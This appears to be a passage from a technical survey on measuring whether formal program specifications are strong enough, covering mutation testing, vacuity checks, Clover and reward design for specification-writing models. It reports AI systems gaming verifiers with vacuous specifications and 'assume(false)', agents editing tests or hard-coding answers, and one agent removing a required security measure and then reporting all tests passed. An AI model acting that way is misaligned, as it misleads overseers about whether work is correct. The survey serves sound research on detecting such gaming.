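The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows and, on those inputs, reject every output that the reference rejects. This requirement lowered the pass rate but raised the largest model's strength score from 37% to 55%.

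It can be hard to judge a specification's strength by reading it. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds a princess, marked "p", on a square grid. The model trained only to pass the verifier wrote a specification that required little more than coordinates between −1 and the edge of the grid. The model trained for strength wrote two conditions: if both coordinates are −1, there is no princess, and if neither is −1, they give her position. Yan and colleagues present this specification as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, neither condition covers a case where only one coordinate is −1, so the specification accepts (−1, 0), which the reference rejects.

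A strength reward also can't tell whether the code does what anyone wanted, because the specifications in this experiment describe existing code, bugs included.

Huang and colleagues dealt with the same incentive when they trained models to write specifications. They gave no reward to attempts that altered the program, or to vacuous specifications such as "ensures true". Otherwise, they explain, a vacuous specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. They also rewarded specifications for rejecting deliberately wrong outputs.

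In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a system invents specifications as exercises and trains a model to write programs that meet them. These specifications don't represent a user's request, so a weak one doesn't give anyone the wrong program. It just makes the exercise easy, which may waste training time.

### AlphaVerus: the same problem without training

A system can drift towards empty specifications even if the model's weights never change. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. The system saved translations that passed verification in a pool of examples for later prompts, so each round could imitate the successes of earlier ones.

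Translations had to pass three filters to enter the pool. The first searched for known tricks, such as "assume(false)" and trivial preconditions. The second prompted the model several times to judge whether the translation matched the original, and rejected the translation if enough answers were negative. The third prompted the model to cheat by writing very simple programs to meet the translated specification, such as one that returns an empty array, and rejected the translation if any of these programs verified.

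Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without these filters. At first only one translation contained "assume(false)". Once that translation was in the pool, later ones copied the phrase, and soon all of them used it. Banning the phrase didn't solve the problem, because the system then produced trivial specifications and found a rarer setting that permits infinite loops.

With the filters on, the system translated about 45% of 562 programs. The resulting examples also helped Llama write code for specifications that people had written independently. It produced verified code for 33% of a set of HumanEval functions, up from 12% with ordinary prompting, although some of that gain came from a better search procedure. The improvement makes it unlikely that most of the translations had weak specifications.

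The cheating filter is useful because it gives a concrete program as evidence that a specification is weak. It would probably have caught the cowbell task. But it finds only weaknesses that a very simple program can exploit, so a specification with one subtle condition missing could pass. It can also reject a faithful specification if the task has a very simple solution.

### Looking for contradictions in a task

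Developers can also check tasks before an agent starts them. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the description. It cites earlier work in which agents given such tasks often edited the tests or hard-coded the expected answers instead of reporting the conflict. In one case, an agent removed a security measure that the task had told it to keep, because a corrupted test required the removal, and then reported that all tests passed.

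In SpecGuard, one agent writes a Lean specification from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two so that Lean can check whether they disagree. A proof of disagreement is reliable only if both translations are faithful, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 were.

The researchers corrupted the tests of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51% of the corrupted tasks and wrongly reported no conflict in 8%. An LLM judge using the same model missed the conflict in 40%. SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" more often, on about a third of the tasks. It also raised false alarms on 6% of uncorrupted tasks, compared with 2% for the judge. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard reported nine.

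The method could also screen training tasks, but it detects tests that reject the behaviour in the description, and the cowbell task has the opposite fault. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least zero, so it accepts wrong answers as well as correct ones without contradicting the description.

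## Measuring a specification with deliberately broken programs

To find specifications that require too little, researchers create mutants, which are copies of a program, an output or a specification with one deliberate change. If a mutant of a program behaves wrongly and still passes verification, the specification is weak.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, illustrate this with a short Java method that swaps the case of a letter. It turns "a" into "A" and "Q" into "q", and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it with two conditions:

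- **Precondition:** the character lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's character table.
- **Postcondition:** if the input is a lower-case letter, the result is an upper-case letter.

Both conditions are faulty. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition lets "a" become "Q" and allows any result for a capital letter. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts this specification anyway. It also accepts an empty specification, whose postcondition is always true.

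A mutation score can tell the two apart. A tool called Major made 33 mutants of the method, each with one small fault, and OpenJML tried to verify every mutant against each specification. The score is the share of mutants that fail:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail verification}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

| Specification | Mutants that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 of 33 | 0.09 |
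| Faulty | 12 of 33 | 0.36 |
| Faulty, with the precondition removed | 13 of 33 | 0.39 |
| Exact postcondition for every case | 31 of 33 | 0.94 |

The score ranks the specifications sensibly, but the scale doesn't run from 0 to 1 as it should. An empty specification rules nothing out, yet it scores 0.09 instead of 0 because OpenJML runs its own safety checks regardless of the specification and couldn't prove a range check for a few mutants. The exact postcondition can't reach 1 because two mutants behave just like the original method.

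The score is also a poor guide to repairs. The precondition is too strict and the postcondition is too loose, but a single number doesn't separate the two faults. Removing the precondition fixes the first, yet the score rises only from 0.36 to 0.39, and even that gain comes from a mutant that fails a range check. If a revision makes the postcondition wrong, the original method no longer verifies, so there is no score.

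Mutants often fail for unrelated reasons. Misu and colleagues traced the failures for 55 specifications and found that only 27% of the failures came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other verification failures in the changed code. The score still tracked human ratings of strength fairly well on those 55 specifications, with a rank correlation of 0.72, so it is useful for comparing specifications even though its absolute value means little.

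### Changing the program

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, built a tool that applies this method to Dafny. It works as follows:

1. Start with a program that verifies.
2. Make one small change to the code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", deleting a statement or using a different variable.
3. Verify the changed program against the same specification.
4. Count the mutant as killed if verification fails and as a survivor if it passes. Leave out mutants that aren't valid programs and those that time out.
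5. Have a person read the survivors.

The score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of killed and surviving mutants. Leaving out timeouts removes one source of false credit, but a mutant can still fail for a reason unrelated to the postcondition. For example, it may break a loop invariant, a condition programmers add to help the verifier reason about a loop.

MutDafny can make 40 kinds of change to a program. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages. The team derived the other ten from 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects, which they reversed to introduce bugs. These ten were somewhat harder for specifications to detect than the standard ones.

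The team made 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. The average program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, but 30,459 mutants survived in total. One person spent eight hours reading 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 pointed to a real weakness, and 50 were inconclusive.

All 77 came from five weak specifications. One, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, guaranteed a well-formed tree but not that the tree contained the new value, so a method that inserts nothing would pass. Language models wrote the other four, including one for the common-elements task that Lahiri discusses. That specification accepts an empty list, a fault that only two of the mutants exposed. A specification can therefore have a high mutation score and still accept a useless program, so the survivors matter more than the score.

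This method also treats the original program as correct. If the code and the specification are based on the same misreading of the request, every mutant is a variation on the wrong program. A specification that exactly describes the wrong behaviour will reject every mutant that changes that behaviour, and so get a perfect score.

### Changing the specification

Hardware engineers developed a related test in the 1990s while using model checking, in which a tool explores the states a design can reach and checks whether a formula holds in all of them. A typical formula requires that every request is eventually followed by a grant. If a fault in the design prevents any request from being sent, the formula holds, but the check doesn't show whether the design would grant a request.

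Ilan Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of this problem, which they called vacuity. To detect it, a tool alters part of the formula and checks the design again. For example, it can replace "a grant follows" with a condition that is never true. If the design still passes, that part of the formula did not affect the result. Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first rounds of verification. This figure summarises one team's experience with hardware, so it may not apply to software. Ben-David and Kupferman add in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity warnings very informative and others meaningless.

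The same trick works on a program's specification. A tester can replace the postcondition with "false", which no output can meet, and verify the program again. If a program that always finishes still passes, no input meets the precondition. This test would expose the "no input" specification for the largest-number program.

Automatic tools do produce specifications like that. Misu and colleagues tested Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model. Houdini starts with a large set of template conditions and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest pass rate of any system in the study, 94% on 120 Java methods, compared with 68% for the best language-model setup. But in 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid test input.

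Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, alter specifications in order to find weak ones. Their tool leaves the program alone and looks for a stricter specification that the program also meets:

1. Start with a program, its specification and a proof that passes.
2. Make one small change to the specification.
3. Discard the new version if it is vacuous, or if it is no stricter than the original in any respect.
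4. Run the whole proof again with the new version.
5. If the proof passes, have a person look at the behaviour that the original allows and the new version forbids, and decide whether anyone wanted it.

For a changed postcondition, the third step discards the new version if the verifier can prove that it accepts everything the original accepts:

$$Post_{original}(x,y) \Rightarrow Post_{new}(x,y)$$

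This filtering is the main reason for changing the specification instead of the program. The verifier can often compare the strength of two logical conditions automatically, which is much harder to do for two pieces of code. Across 14 specifications, 61 changes survived, and the team judged 13 of them to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate was much lower than in MutDafny's sample, but the two studies used different programs, and the team had planted faults in some of the specifications here.

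Small changes to a specification can't usually add a requirement that is missing altogether. For example, if the upper-bound specification for the largest-number program is changed from "at least as large as every element" to "larger than every element", the correct program fails, so the change doesn't survive. Swapping one symbol also won't add the missing condition that the result must be an element. Proofs can also break for unrelated reasons. In one test with a faulty sorting specification and a correct program, none of 50 changes survived, because extra loop invariants in the code made the proofs fail.

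Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, but mutation gave the first hint of a bug in only two of the systems. One was a file server whose specification would have let it answer every request with an error. A simpler check found five of the bugs by flagging outputs that the postcondition doesn't fully constrain, or inputs that it never mentions. Two of these five were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where a program that returned a single zero byte, whatever it was asked to encrypt, would have passed verification.

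The remaining three bugs were in the specification of a blockchain protocol, which includes a description of what an attacker can do. One restricted the attacker too much, while the other two let participants send messages they shouldn't have been able to. The safety proof passed because the errors cancelled out. The team found them by handwriting small proofs about particular cases.

### Changing the output

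A third approach leaves both the program and the specification alone. It takes an input x with a right output y, replaces y with a wrong output y′, and checks whether the specification rejects the pair. A rejection requires this:

$$Pre(x) \;\text{ and not }\; Post(x,y')$$

The first part matters because a specification allows any output for an input outside its precondition. The score is the share of wrong input-output pairs that the specification rejects.

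Huang and colleagues give an example with four wrong pairs for a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The first specification below requires the result to be at least as large as every element, but only when the list isn't empty. The second also requires the result to be an element of the list in that case, but still doesn't fix the result for an empty list.

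| Input | Wrong output | Upper bound | Upper bound and element |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Score** | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

This approach needs correct outputs but not necessarily a program, so someone who understands the request can supply the examples. The hacks in Verus-SpecGym are wrong outputs of this kind. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) applied the method to Lahiri's common-elements specification, which scored 0.6 because it rejects outputs with extra elements but not outputs with missing ones.

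A failed proof doesn't show that the specification rejects a program, since the verifier may have stopped without finding a proof that exists. Goldweber and colleagues therefore also try to prove the opposite. Suppose a sorting specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, and a tester expects it to reject [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. When the verifier fails to prove the rejection, the tester asks it to prove that the specification accepts this output. That proof succeeds, which confirms the bug in the specification.

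Hand-picked outputs cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A uniqueness test removes this limit by asking a solver to search for any input with two acceptable outputs:

$$Pre(x) \;\text{ and }\; Post(x,y_1) \;\text{ and }\; Post(x,y_2) \;\text{ and }\; y_1 \neq y_2$$

For the upper-bound specification and the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the solver could return 5 and 6, two different outputs that the specification accepts. The exact specification allows no such pair, because both outputs would have to be in the list and each would have to be at least as large as the other, so they would be equal. If the solver can prove this, and the specification accepts the right output, then the proof rules out every possible wrong output at once.

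The test is misleading when a task has several right answers. If a user wants the common elements of two arrays in any order, a faithful specification should accept both [1, 2] and [2, 1]. Ordinary mutants have the same problem, because a mutant that only changes the order of the elements isn't wrong. An author who keeps tightening the specification until it rejects every alternative will end up requiring a particular order that the user didn't ask for.

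A vacuous precondition also passes the uniqueness test. If no input meets the precondition, no input has two acceptable outputs. Huang and colleagues use a stricter standard that closes this gap. It requires the program's own output, p(x), to be the only one the specification allows for any input, including inputs outside the precondition:

$$\text{for every } x, y:\quad \big(Pre(x) \Rightarrow Post(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow y = p(x)$$

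The "no input" specification fails this stricter test, but so do some good specifications. Binary search needs a sorted list, so its specification rightly allows any result for an unsorted one. The program still returns something for an unsorted list, so the specification counts as weak under this test.

Solvers can't always settle such questions. A less demanding option is property-based testing, which checks a condition against many automatically generated values. According to a summary of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, this method flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

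### Separate scores for the precondition and postcondition

Spec-Harness replaces the single mutation score with four scores. It runs the original method on a set of inputs to find out which ones the method handles and what it returns. It then makes wrong outputs by fixed rules, such as raising or lowering a whole number by 1 or 2.

| Score | What it counts | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | Pairs (x, y) for which Pre(x) implies Post(x, y) | The postcondition is wrong |
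| Wrong outputs rejected | Pairs (x, y′) for which Pre(x) holds and Post(x, y′) doesn't | The postcondition is too weak, or the precondition excludes x |
| Valid inputs allowed | Inputs the method handles for which Pre(x) holds | The precondition excludes too much |
| Bad inputs excluded | Inputs on which the method fails for which Pre(x) doesn't hold | The precondition excludes too little |

For each item, OpenJML tries to prove both the condition and its opposite. If neither proof succeeds, the item doesn't count, so a timeout isn't mistaken for a detected fault.

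The letter-case method shows how the scores indicate what to repair. Suppose the test inputs are "a", "m", "Q", "+" and "~", with two wrong outputs for each. The wrong outputs are "B" and "a" for the input "a", and "N" and "m" for the input "m". The faulty postcondition rejects the outputs "a" and "m" because they aren't capitals, but accepts "B" and "N". It also accepts every wrong output for the other three inputs.

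| Specification | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Valid inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 5/5 | 2/10 | 3/5 |
| Precondition removed | 5/5 | 2/10 | 5/5 |
| Exact postcondition, old precondition | 5/5 | 6/10 | 3/5 |
| Both repairs | 5/5 | 10/10 | 5/5 |

The fourth score doesn't apply, because the method never fails on any character. In the third row, the postcondition is exact, but the specification still accepts four wrong outputs for the inputs "+" and "~", which the old precondition excludes. The low score for valid inputs shows that the problem is in the precondition.

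Misu and colleagues applied these scores to 14,934 specifications that had passed verification. Most came from language models and the rest from Houdini and another older tool. Nearly 23% had no postcondition at all. Only 36% had postconditions that accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

That threshold is only a rough measure of quality. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the threshold on whether a specification was adequate in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, a flaw the two postcondition scores don't measure directly.

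The team also gave coding agents the scores as feedback. Each agent had to write specifications for two sets of 120 Java methods, with ten tool calls per method. The table shows how many specifications verified and reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores on test data the agents hadn't seen.

| Agent | First set, verifier only | First set, with scores | Second set, verifier only | Second set, with scores |
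|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 52% | 62% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 60% | 75% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 57% | 63% | 25% | 28% |

The gains were statistically significant for Codex on both sets and for Claude Code on the first. But stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and on the second set the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 68% to 45%. This is probably still better for users, because they can see when a proof fails but not when a specification is weak.

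### Rewarding a model for rejecting wrong outputs

In the training experiments by Yan and colleagues, rewarding models for passing the verifier led them to write specifications with very little content. Huang and colleagues tested whether wrong outputs could correct this. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs, with a reward of up to 1 for each attempt:

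$$\text{reward} = 0.05\,(\text{usable code}) + 0.15\,(\text{compiles}) + 0.30\,(\text{verifies}) + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

An attempt could earn the last part of the reward only if it verified. Before training began, other language models had chosen the test inputs and about twelve wrong outputs per program. If the model under training had chosen them, it could have earned a high reward by picking errors that its specification already ruled out. Even without that incentive, a model that leaves the empty-list case out of a specification may well leave it out of the tests too.

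The researchers compared this reward with one like Yan and colleagues' strength reward, which the model receives when its specification is at least as strong as a reference. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 232 contest programs that weren't in the training data. The model had eight attempts at each program.

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
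|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Reward for matching a reference | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The new reward improved all three measures, although the model still failed to produce a verified specification for most of the programs. The middle column must include specifications that didn't verify, because the share of wrong outputs rejected is higher than the share of programs with a verified specification. Those specifications may reject correct outputs too, so the other two columns are better evidence that the specifications improved.

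Another experiment, with a smaller model, shows why the reward has to include verification. When the team removed it, the share of wrong outputs rejected in a single attempt rose from 22% to 29%, but the share of specifications that passed verification fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write strict specifications that the verifier couldn't prove.

Huang and colleagues say that rewarding a specification for rejecting wrong outputs works better than the reference-based reward because it has a finer scale. Their example is a method that searches a list for a name. The reference specification required the name to be in the list if the method answers "true", but put no condition on "false". It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against references added a condition for "false" that covered only the first item in the list, and its specification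 rejected five. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, and a better one could not have earned more. The model trained on wrong outputs required "true" exactly when the name is in the list, and its specification rejected all eight.

### A perfect score for a program that compresses nothing

All these methods can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, is a good example. For data d smaller than one gigabyte, its main theorem is:

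$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the theorem holds at every compression level. It accepts only the original data as the final result, so it would get a perfect score for rejecting wrong outputs and would also pass the uniqueness test. But a compressor and decompressor that both just copy their input also satisfy the theorem, because it puts no condition on the compressed file, which is what users of a compression library care about.

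*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, says that beyond this theorem, the project's proofs also cover a checksum, the DEFLATE file format, and a method of assigning short codes to common symbols. These proofs rule out some bad programs, but they don't obviously require compression. DEFLATE lets a program store data uncompressed, so a program could write valid files without making anything smaller.

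Adding the missing requirement isn't easy, either. No program can shrink every possible input and still recover it exactly, because there are fewer short files than long ones. A theorem that the output is always smaller than the input would therefore be false. Engineers would have to state a narrower requirement, such as a maximum output size for certain kinds of data.

Some parts of the library had no specification for a mutation tool to test. The post's author removed the proofs and documentation, then had Claude attack the remaining code with more than 105 million automatically generated test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program if the file listed its contents as several exabytes of data. The code that reads ZIP archives was one of the parts without a specification, since it had no theorems. Claude also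 found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which is part of the trusted base.

Benchmarks cover some of what the theorem leaves out. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote parts of lean-zip to make it faster. Lean rechecked the proof after each change, and separate benchmarks measured performance. In one test, the rewritten lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version.

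This arrangement works only if the benchmarks measure everything important that the theorem doesn't cover. If they measured only speed, an agent could make the software much faster by turning off compression, and the proof would still hold. Lorica reports a similar case in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed every test.

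## Checking code, comments and specification against one another: Clover

Mutation tests rely on code or outputs that somebody already trusts. Clover, which researchers at Stanford and VMware Research released in 2023 and published in 2024, was the first full attempt to do without either. It takes three versions of a program: the code, a formal specification, and a description in ordinary language (the docstring). It checks whether all three agree, without trying to establish that any one of them is correct. The idea is that a mistake in one version probably won't appear in the other two.

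### Six checks

One of the six checks is the usual proof in Dafny that the code meets the specification. For the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one version from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. According to the team's Stanford AI Lab article, *Clover*, the system compares two programs by running them on the same test inputs, two specifications by having Dafny try to prove them equivalent, and two descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing. The last two columns show how many of 60 correct programs passed.

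| Check | Method of comparison | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification | Dafny proof | 60 | 60 |
| Specification to code | Five test inputs | 53 | 57 |
| Specification to description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 60 |
| Description to specification | Dafny proof | 51 | 53 |
| Code to description | GPT-4's judgement | 58 | 60 |
| Description to code | Five test inputs | 49 | 56 |
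| **All six** | | **45** | **52** |

Clover rebuilds the code from the specification to expose weak specifications. If a specification for the largest-number program says only that the result is at least as large as every element, GPT-4 might write a program that returns something larger. But it might also infer the intended program and write that instead, which would hide the weakness. The team replaced the programs' names with meaningless ones to make this inference harder.

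### Results on textbook programs

The team wrote the 60 programs by hand, at the level of a computer science textbook, and made four wrong variants of each. One variant changes the description, one weakens the specification, one weakens both, and one changes the code and specification together. Dafny verified all 240 variants, but Clover rejected every one. Clover accepted 75% of the correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 87% when each check had ten attempts and needed only one success.

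Clover's perfect rejection record depends heavily on rebuilding the specification from the description. That check rejected all 60 programs whose only fault was a weakened specification. With ten attempts, rebuilding the code from the specification rejected 16 of them, and rebuilding the description rejected 13. GPT-4 was good at noticing when two descriptions contradicted each other but often missed when one omitted something.

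Clover also found mistakes in a set of 50 human-written Dafny programs. It could handle 33 of them and rejected nine, six of which were faulty. Most of the six had preconditions that excluded inputs the description allowed, such as empty arrays. The most striking was meant to decide whether one list occurs inside another, but its last line sets the answer to "false" regardless of what the search found. Dafny accepted the program because its postcondition amounts to "if the list occurs, then true", which holds for any answer.

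These figures describe GPT-4 in 2023, and many of the correct programs failed only because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. It produced correct code and specifications for 24 of the 60 programs on the first try when given just the descriptions. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, solved 76% of Clover's problems within four tries, under a different test.

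Amster and colleagues improved the checking with a tool that keeps only Clover's step from specification to description. One model describes the specification without seeing the request, and another compares that description with the request. On a test set based on Clover's programs, the tool accepted 91.7% of faithful specifications and flagged 94.5% of defective ones. Clover's version of this step rejected only 40% to 70% of each type of wrong variant on a single attempt.

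Hiding the request from the describing model matters because a model that has seen it tends to echo it. When Amster and colleagues showed that model the request, the share of defects the tool flagged fell by 6 to 9 percentage points across the four formal languages they tested. However, a separate description may not help a strong judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 95.6% on faithful and defective Dafny specifications when it compared the request and specification directly, with a list of harmless rewrites to ignore, and 95.3% when it was also given a separately written description.

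### What the theory assumes

The Clover team also analysed why a rebuilding check should work. Suppose x is a description and y is a specification. The model rebuilds a specification from x, and the check passes if it means the same as y. The analysis makes two assumptions:

- **Alignment:** The meaning that the model most often gives to x matches y with probability c₁ if x and y really agree, and c₀ if they don't. The team assumes that c₁ is close to 1 and c₀ is close to 0.
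- **Concentration:** With probability at least p, the model produces its favourite meaning at least a fraction l of the time, and any other single meaning at most a fraction u of the time. The team assumes that p is close to 1 and u is very small, but l can be as low as 30%.

If Clover can also compare meanings perfectly, these bounds follow for a single attempt:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{x and y agree}) \ge l\,p\,c_1$$

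$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{x and y disagree}) \le c_0 + (1-c_0)\big(1-p+p\,u\big)$$

For example, if l is 0.3, p and c₁ are 0.95, u is 0.01 and c₀ is 0.02, a matching pair passes at least 27% of the time and a mismatched pair at most 8%. Repeating the check helps matching pairs more. Over ten attempts, a 30% chance of success becomes 97%, while a 1% chance becomes about 10%.

The experiments only partly support the assumptions. Comparison was far from perfect. On one attempt, the check that rebuilds the description from the specification passed 30% of the variants with altered descriptions. The six checks also weren't independent. If they had been, about 59% of correct programs would have passed all six on one attempt, but 75% did, because easy programs tended to pass everything. The team therefore didn't extend the theory to the full system. This dependence could also help wrong programs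 pass, since a model that misreads a task in one check may misread it in the others.

The most doubtful assumption is that c₀ is close to 0, meaning that if a specification is wrong, the model wouldn't usually write the same wrong specification itself. That is plausible for errors the team planted, but less so when the same model wrote the specification being checked. In the test by Dai and colleagues, one model produced a particular wrong specification more often than the correct one. In a case like that, repeating the check makes the wrong specification more likely to pass.

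However, when GPT-4 wrote code and specifications from Clover's descriptions, Clover accepted none of its about 650 incorrect attempts. Many probably failed because they were invalid Dafny, which is easy to detect. Also, people had written the descriptions, so GPT-4 wrote only two of the three versions that Clover compared.

### A requirement missing from all three versions

Suppose somebody wants the highest temperature in a list of readings. The sensor records 999 when it fails, and those readings shouldn't count. A model overlooks this and writes all three versions:

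- **Description:** Returns the largest number in a non-empty list.
- **Specification:** If the list is not empty, the result is at least as large as every element and is itself an element.
- **Code:** Start with the first number, go through the rest, and keep the larger number each time.

For the list [3, 999, 5], the program returns 999 instead of 5. Here is how it does on Clover's checks.

| Check | What happens |
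|---|---|
| Code meets specification | Dafny proves that the code returns the largest element |
| Specification to code | The new program also returns 999, so the outputs match |
| Specification to description | The new description also asks for the largest number |
| Description to specification | The new specification is equivalent to the original |
| Code to description | The new description also asks for the largest number |
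| Description to code | The new program also returns 999, so the outputs match |

Clover's test set contains a program with this specification, and it passed all six checks on the first attempt. The program was correct there because nobody had asked for anything else. If someone had asked for something else and received this program, its code, comments and specification would be the same, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the error.

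The Clover team acknowledged that the system can't detect an omission shared by all three versions. They expected such omissions to be rare, because models learn from human writing, and said they hadn't seen one in their experiments. But their test set left out variants in which all three versions change, so it was poorly suited to finding them.

If the user writes the description, a model can't drop a requirement from it, but the user can still leave one out. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that when a specification is missing part of the intent, the user's description is probably missing it too.

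Later methods that translate a specification back and forth have the same limit. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026; Barrett also worked on Clover) translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions can still be equivalent. About 16% of the rules that passed still seemed to have changed in meaning, according to a separate language model that is fairly unreliable on legal text.

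### Specifications that copy the code

A model that sees the code before writing a specification can easily pass verification by restating what the code does. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 that gave wrong answers.

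On the correct programs, 37% of GPT-5.5's specifications verified when the model saw only the code, and 25% when it also saw the request. One task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern that grows in steps. The code returned 2n(n−1)+1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal that formula, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the request, it defined the count step by step, as the request did. This second specification is better evidence of what the user wanted, but the verifier couldn't prove that its definition led to the formula.

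Copying the formula from the code into the specification does no harm here, because the formula is right. If the code had wrongly returned 2n(n−1), it would have verified just as easily against a specification copied from it.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models the request and an incorrect program, without saying that it was incorrect. A specification faithful to the request should fail verification against such a program, but 33 of GPT-5.5's specifications passed. Using automatic tests, the team classified 27 of these as following the faulty code and six as merely too weak. Passes were rare because few specifications verified even with correct programs, where only 126 passed. About a fifth of all passes were therefore for wrong programs. That share depends on the mix of programs. The team had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may do better.

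Mutation testing rarely exposes a specification copied from the code, but Clover can detect one if the description is independent of the code. Rebuilding the specification from the original description exposed all 60 variants in which the code and specification had changed together. Clover would not provide this protection if a model had also written the description from the code.

### Proving that code and specification imply each other

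Clover looks for weak specifications by having a model write another program and seeing whether it behaves differently. Zeng and colleagues use a proof instead. Dafny first proves that the code meets the specification, as usual, and then tries to prove the reverse, that the specification allows no output except the code's:

$$\text{for every } x, y:\quad \big(Pre(x) \text{ and } Post(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow y = p(x)$$

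Their example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with a postcondition that requires only that the result be at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, a result of 4 satisfies the postcondition, but the program returns 5, so the reverse proof fails. This test ignores inputs outside the precondition, unlike the stricter standard that Huang and colleagues use.

A two-way proof still doesn't check anything against the user's request. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification into ordinary language and the user confirms that it matches what they meant. In their tests, Grok 4 translated the specifications and Claude 4 stood in for the user.

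The translation prompt tells the model to imagine the simplest program that meets the specification and describe that program, which makes gaps in the specification easier to see. One task was to check whether a visitor's route through a museum was possible, and a weak specification required only that the answer be one of four permitted messages. From this, Grok 4 described a program that approves every route.

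The two-way proof rules out postconditions that accept outputs the code would never produce, but it doesn't catch errors that the code and specification share. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange players in a knockout tournament. The code returns 2 to the power n−1 for n players, and the specification requires exactly that, so each implies the other. For four players, this gives 8, but the right answer is 24 if each starting position counts separately, or 3 if only the possible match-ups matter.

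Zeng and colleagues say that the translation step caught this error, and Claude 4 did score the match 5 out of 100. But the explanation printed with the score is about ski-resort revenues, apparently from another problem, so it isn't good evidence that Claude 4 noticed the mistake.

A program with a faulty precondition can also pass the two-way proof, because both directions apply only to inputs that meet the precondition. One of the human-written programs that Clover rejected passed the proof even though it requires a non-empty array and its description allows an empty one. A vacuous precondition passes for the same reason.

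A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. Only 61% of Clover's own programs passed the two-way test, even though the team had written the specifications to allow a single output for each input. Some of those specifications may be weak, but Dafny can also fail to prove things that are true. The Clover team had already found two conditions that Dafny couldn't prove equivalent, though both meant that a number occurs exactly once in an array.

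Zeng and colleagues also tested the 50 human-written programs and reported eight problems, some of them serious, that Clover's team hadn't listed. For example, a program for finding the last position of a number in a sorted array skipped the final element, and its specification always allowed the answer −1 ("not found"). Four of the eight problems were in programs that use helper functions, which Clover couldn't have checked, but it may have accepted some of the others.

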